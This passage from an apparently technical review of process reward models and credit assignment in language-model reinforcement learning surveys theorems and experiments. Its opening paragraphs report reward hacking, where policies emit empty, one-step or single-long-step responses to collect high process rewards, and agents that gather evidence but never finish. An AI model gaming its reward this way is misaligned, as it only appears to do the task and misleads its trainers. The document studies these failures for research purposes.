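*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* independently tests PURE. The researchers used PURE's code on the same three Qwen models and ran each combination of model and reward three times. They compared a process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K with one trained on the same solutions without those labels.

The reward model trained on human labels led to reward hacking with all three policies, even with answer checks on 10% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates when trained on the reward model's scores alone. The policies eventually wrote empty or extremely short responses, which scored about 0.65. Taking the minimum is therefore not a reliable defence against reward hacking, and checking a tenth of the answers may not be enough.

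The reward model trained without labels did much better. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training on its scores alone, with no sign of reward hacking. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 54.3% for the 7B policy, compared with 52.6% when trained with answer checks, and 47.3% for the 1.5B policy, compared with 43.2%. These are good results for process rewards used alone, but they cover only small models and school-level or competition maths.

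Qwen2.5-7B did learn to exploit the unsupervised model after about 100 updates, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it named only the two possible cases and received a reward of 0.99. These runs used PURE's corrected baseline, so a faulty baseline is not the only cause of one-step responses. Taking the minimum step score also encourages them, because continuing after a step that scores 0.99 can hardly raise the reward and may lower it.

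The researchers then trained another process reward model by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The policy stopped writing empty responses and instead put a complete solution into one long step. Which exploit appears therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method.

Agents that use tools have shown similar failures. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found the same pattern in video editing after 30 updates. The agent continued to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result, much like the policies that planned but never calculated.

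The video-editing researchers then reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. This avoided the damage, but the gain was very small, with an average score of 0.568 compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. The schedule also requires knowing when the process reward stops being useful, and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* leaves open how to detect that without measuring success directly.

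Some developers use process rewards for narrower purposes. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training agents on tasks that can run to 192,000 tokens. Its process rewards penalise mixed languages and badly formatted tool calls, and favour well-structured intermediate reasoning. The training adds them to rewards for speed and task performance. A program can check the format of a tool call without judging the reasoning behind it, so this part of the reward avoids DeepSeek's objection that it is hard to determine whether a step is correct.

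## Whether learning needs feedback finer than one score per response

A check that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" gives at most one bit of information about a response that may contain thousands of tokens. It does not show which tokens mattered, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Advocates of finer feedback usually conclude that training on such sparse rewards needs either an impractical number of responses or labels for individual steps.

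The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because how hard it is to learn from totals depends on how the reward is built. Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options each, which makes 1,024 possible solutions. If each option adds a fixed amount to the total, a learner has eleven unknowns to find: the total for one starting solution and the effect of switching each step. Eleven exact totals are enough to find them and predict the other 1,013. If instead one solution scores 1 and all others score 0, the learner may have to try nearly all of them.

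### Learning step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. Their method, mentioned earlier, chooses the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. Suppose the data contains n solutions of H steps each, with true totals between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

| J_learned(π) − J(π) | ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C(π) × log(N/δ) / n )

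J(π) is the average true total reward of policy π, and J_learned(π) is its average total under the learned step rewards. N is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the policy that generated the data did.

For a fixed error, the number of solutions n has to grow with H³, where H is the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions. This growth is polynomial, whereas with exponential growth the number of solutions required could double with every added step.

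When step rewards are fitted to totals, their errors can cancel, with one step's reward too high and another's too low. The proof limits this problem by using states that many solutions share. What happens after such a state does not depend on how the solution got there, so the data combines different beginnings with different endings. If the error varied among the beginnings, many of these combinations would have the wrong total and the fit would be poor. In a good fit, the summed error before a shared state must therefore be nearly the same for every beginning, and the summed error after it must nearly cancel that amount. The fitted rewards then also give nearly correct totals for a new policy that visits the same states, even if the individual step rewards are wrong.

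The theorem assumes that:

- the true reward is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action
- a known class of candidate reward functions contains the true one
- the data covers the state–action pairs that the new policy reaches

The size of the class matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. Going from a million candidates to a trillion roughly doubles that term. But if the class leaves out the true reward, more data may not remove the error. If the new policy takes a step that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

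### When every prefix is a separate state

In the ten-step example, suppose the data policy picks each option half the time and the new policy always picks the better one. If the state is just the step number, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the data policy did, so C = 2.

For a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far. The new policy then reaches its last state–action pair every time, while the data policy reaches it once in 1,024 attempts, so C is 1,024 and doubles with every added step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when tokens are appended to the context, covering state–action pairs essentially means covering complete responses. The bound is still valid, but C grows exponentially with the number of steps.

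A coarser state improves coverage. In algebra, for example, the state could be the current equation, regardless of the steps that led to it. But the whole-response reward must then be a sum of rewards that depend only on these coarser states. An email that says "Monday" and later "Tuesday" cannot be penalized for the contradiction unless the state records the first day. If the state is the full prefix, any whole-response reward can be written as such a sum, but coverage is worst. The theorem is most useful when a compact state retains everything that later rewards depend on.

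Coverage is usually better in fine-tuning than in this example, because the new policy starts as a copy of the one that generated the data. If the data policy already takes the preferred option 90% of the time, C is only about 8 after 20 steps, even with full prefixes as states, compared with more than a million if it takes that option 50% of the time.

Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to pairwise preferences, where the error bound gains a factor of exp(2V), with V the range of possible totals. The factor is 7.4 for a range of one point and about 22,000 for a range of five. They attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters choose a response that leads by five points 99.3% of the time, so their choices are weak evidence of whether the lead is five points or six.

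### The price of having only totals

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much data a learner loses by seeing only totals. Offline means that the learner works from a fixed dataset. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so totals can be as large as H. (The exponents below are therefore not directly comparable with the H³ above.)

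Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one from about C × H⁴/ε² solutions, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that some problems need about H⁴/ε² solutions even when C is at most 2. When the data includes every step's reward, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε². If a learner can attain that lower bound, a learner given only totals needs about H times as many solutions, or about 20 times as many for a 20-step task.

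The hard case in the proof is a fixed chain with two options per step, so the extra difficulty does not come from exploration or poor coverage. But the theorem allows noisy outcomes that equal the true total only on average. A program that checks answers usually gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so this worst case may be too pessimistic when such a program provides the feedback.

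*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares outcome labels with step labels for training a verifier, a model that judges solutions. For chains of n steps without redundancy, training with outcome labels requires more examples than training with step labels, by a factor that grows as n/log n. On 20-step chains, the measured factor was 6.7. If every example has a label for each of its 20 steps, step supervision would still use about three times as many individual labels as outcome supervision.

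### When one wrong step ruins the result

A proof is valid only if every step is valid. The reward is then a product of step scores that are each 0 or 1:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H

Ren and Xie prove that learning from such outcomes can require a number of solutions proportional to 2^H, even when C is at most 2. Suppose one of two options is right at each step and the data policy chooses at random. With H = 20 steps, about one solution in a million succeeds, and a failure does not show which steps were wrong. Their bound implies that a learner needs more than 260,000 solutions to guarantee an average success rate within 1/8 of the best policy's. If each step had a correct label, one solution would be enough to learn the right option at every step.

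Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but this does not help because nearly every recorded outcome is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The product can also be written as a prefix-conditioned sum. That makes the full prefix the state and the coverage coefficient 2^H, so this result is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues.

Outcome rewards can still work in mathematics because a pretrained model does not choose at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and training can reinforce those successes, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Outcome rewards fail when successes are too rare to sample. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 responses contains no correct answer 98% of the time, so GRPO usually provides no training signal.

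Outcome labels can teach a model to check individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its reasoning about a solution before predicting whether the solution succeeds, and is rewarded only for the prediction. If the predictions are accurate and success depends closely on which steps are right, the written reasoning must contain information about those steps. The argument is weaker when solutions often succeed despite wrong steps. It also assumes accurate predictions, so it does not show how many examples the model needs to predict accurately.

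### Early steps in long chains

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final outcomes are needed to tell whether an early step was good. In this model, each later step blurs the difference, for example because the solver may repair a mistake or spoil a good start. Let Δ² measure the difference right after step t, and let η be the largest fraction of it that survives each later step. Telling a good step from a bad one then takes at least roughly

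1 / ( Δ² × η^(H−t) )

outcomes. With Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is 32 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes extends the first limit by fewer than seven steps.

This limit is real, but it matters less for training than it may seem, because it arises as a step's effect on success shrinks. If about half of all attempts succeed, a step at the 110-step limit changes the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points. Getting one such step wrong therefore does little harm, although many small effects can add up. A developer who wants every step to be correct, even when the final answer is right, needs another source of feedback.

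Another assumption of the model is that every step reduces the difference. If a wrong number carries through unchanged to the final answer, η is 1 and the signal doesn't fade.

Checks at intermediate points shorten the distance to the next piece of feedback. Emadi finds that even spacing is best if every step blurs the signal equally. But the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain to keep the amount of data needed polynomial.

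### Better credit from the same answer checks

These theorems concern the information in the labels, but a training algorithm may not use all of it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested credit assignment in isolation by changing only how PPO estimates advantages. It kept PPO's settings and used the same check of the final answer as the reward, whereas the detoxification experiment gave the same total reward at different points.

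At each boundary between steps, VinePPO uses the current policy to sample several continuations of the text so far. As in Math-Shepherd, the fraction that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that text. Every token in a step then receives the change in value over that step as its advantage.

This is practical because a program can restart a language model from any point by feeding it the text so far. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them. With nine continuations, an estimate has a standard error of up to 0.17. These errors are random and average out over many updates, unlike those of a value network.

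When Kazemnejad and colleagues used the value networks in standard PPO to rank alternative next steps, the rankings were barely better than chance. This may explain why GRPO can give every token in a response the same advantage and still compete with PPO.

The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Its updates generally took longer, but it passed the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the total time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy.

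The experiment used no step labels, so finer credit assignment can help even when the feedback is one verdict per response. However, VinePPO checked many more answers than the other methods because it also checked every continuation.

### Measuring only a few steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so measuring the value at every boundary wastes computation. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbePO*, measure it at only a few:

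1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and GRPO computes their advantages.
2. The program ranks the step boundaries by how uncertain the policy is about the next few tokens.
3. At up to five boundaries across the group, the policy writes eight continuations each.
4. The program moves each measured success rate a third of the way towards the group's average, to reduce noise.
5. Each token's advantage rises or falls with the change in value over its segment, while the response's average advantage stays the same.

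Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so a correct response has a GRPO advantage of 1. Two of eight continuations from the midpoint of that response succeed. The adjusted value falls from 50% at the start to 33% at the midpoint, then rises to 100% at the end. ProbePO gives tokens in the first half an advantage of 0.17 and tokens in the second half 1.83, while GRPO would give every token 1.

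Keeping the average fixed requires subtracting a quantity that depends on later text, which can bias the updates, as with some of the redistribution methods.

The table compares three methods on DeepSeekMath-7B. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks | Extra continuations per update | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.55 | 17.62 | 0 | – |
| VinePPO | 43.69 | 17.31 | 27,265 | 944 |
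| ProbePO | 45.81 | 19.34 | At most 2,560 | 231 |

ProbePO did better than VinePPO with about a quarter of the computation. VinePPO scored higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but slightly lower on average, so its original advantage did not hold on every benchmark. VinePPO's original MATH-500 result was 46.0%, but the studies used different graders.

After the same number of updates, ProbePO's average was 1.9 points higher than GRPO's on another model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.9 points higher on one with 4 billion. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained for about 11 hours with each method on the same hardware, ProbePO led by 1.95 points. This comparison is fairer because GRPO could make more updates in the time ProbePO used for continuations. It does not show whether GRPO would have done better with larger groups.

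Measuring at random positions instead of uncertain ones lowered the average by 1.3 points, and removing the adjustment towards the group's average lowered it by 1.2. Each figure seems to come from one training run, so chance may explain part of these differences.

### Why the results cannot be ranked together

The survey by Zhang covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose a method for assigning credit. It gives no overall ranking, because the papers differ in their models, data, answer checkers and amounts of computation. A three-point improvement in one study may be harder to achieve than a ten-point improvement in another.

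Chance is also hard to rule out because many papers lack evidence from repeated training runs. Zhang examined the reporting in 42 of the papers and found such evidence in only one of the 15 on reasoning, compared with nine of the 27 on agents and related settings.

With a fixed amount of computation, developers can sample more responses and assign credit crudely, or sample fewer and assign it more precisely. Zhang found no paper that systematically examines which is better, but expects precise credit to become more worthwhile as responses get longer. ProbePO, published after the cutoff for Zhang's survey, provides evidence for one model at one training time.

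### Agents with very long runs

An agent that runs commands or opens web pages often receives a score only after many turns. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks and shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

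Researchers have mostly tested credit assignment methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, so there is little direct evidence for the longest tasks. Finer credit seems more necessary on those tasks, since one wrong command at turn 3 can lower the probability of dozens of sensible actions after it. In one study that Zhang describes, agents trained on a single final score started repeating the same actions.

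Zhang roughly estimates in the survey that the signal per action in a 100-turn run is about a hundredth of that in a single-turn task. However, Zhang notes that the noise depends on the policy, the baseline and how the actions are related, so no fixed multiplier applies.

VinePPO's approach is harder to use here because feeding the text back into the model does not restore the files, web pages or databases that the agent has changed. A fair continuation needs a saved copy of the whole environment, and restoring it can take seconds or minutes. Some methods therefore train a value network for whole turns. Others have a language model judge each turn after seeing the outcome, but that judgment relies on an untested guess about what would have happened otherwise.

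Without such a restart, even a complete log of the text may not show whether an action helped. Suppose an agent reboots a server in half of its runs, depending on a condition that the log does not record, and every run succeeds. The reboots may have rescued runs that would have failed. Or those runs may have been going to succeed anyway, and a reboot would have ruined the others. Both possibilities produce the same log, so Zhang concludes that no method using only the text, the actions and the outcomes can determine whether rebooting was good or bad on average.
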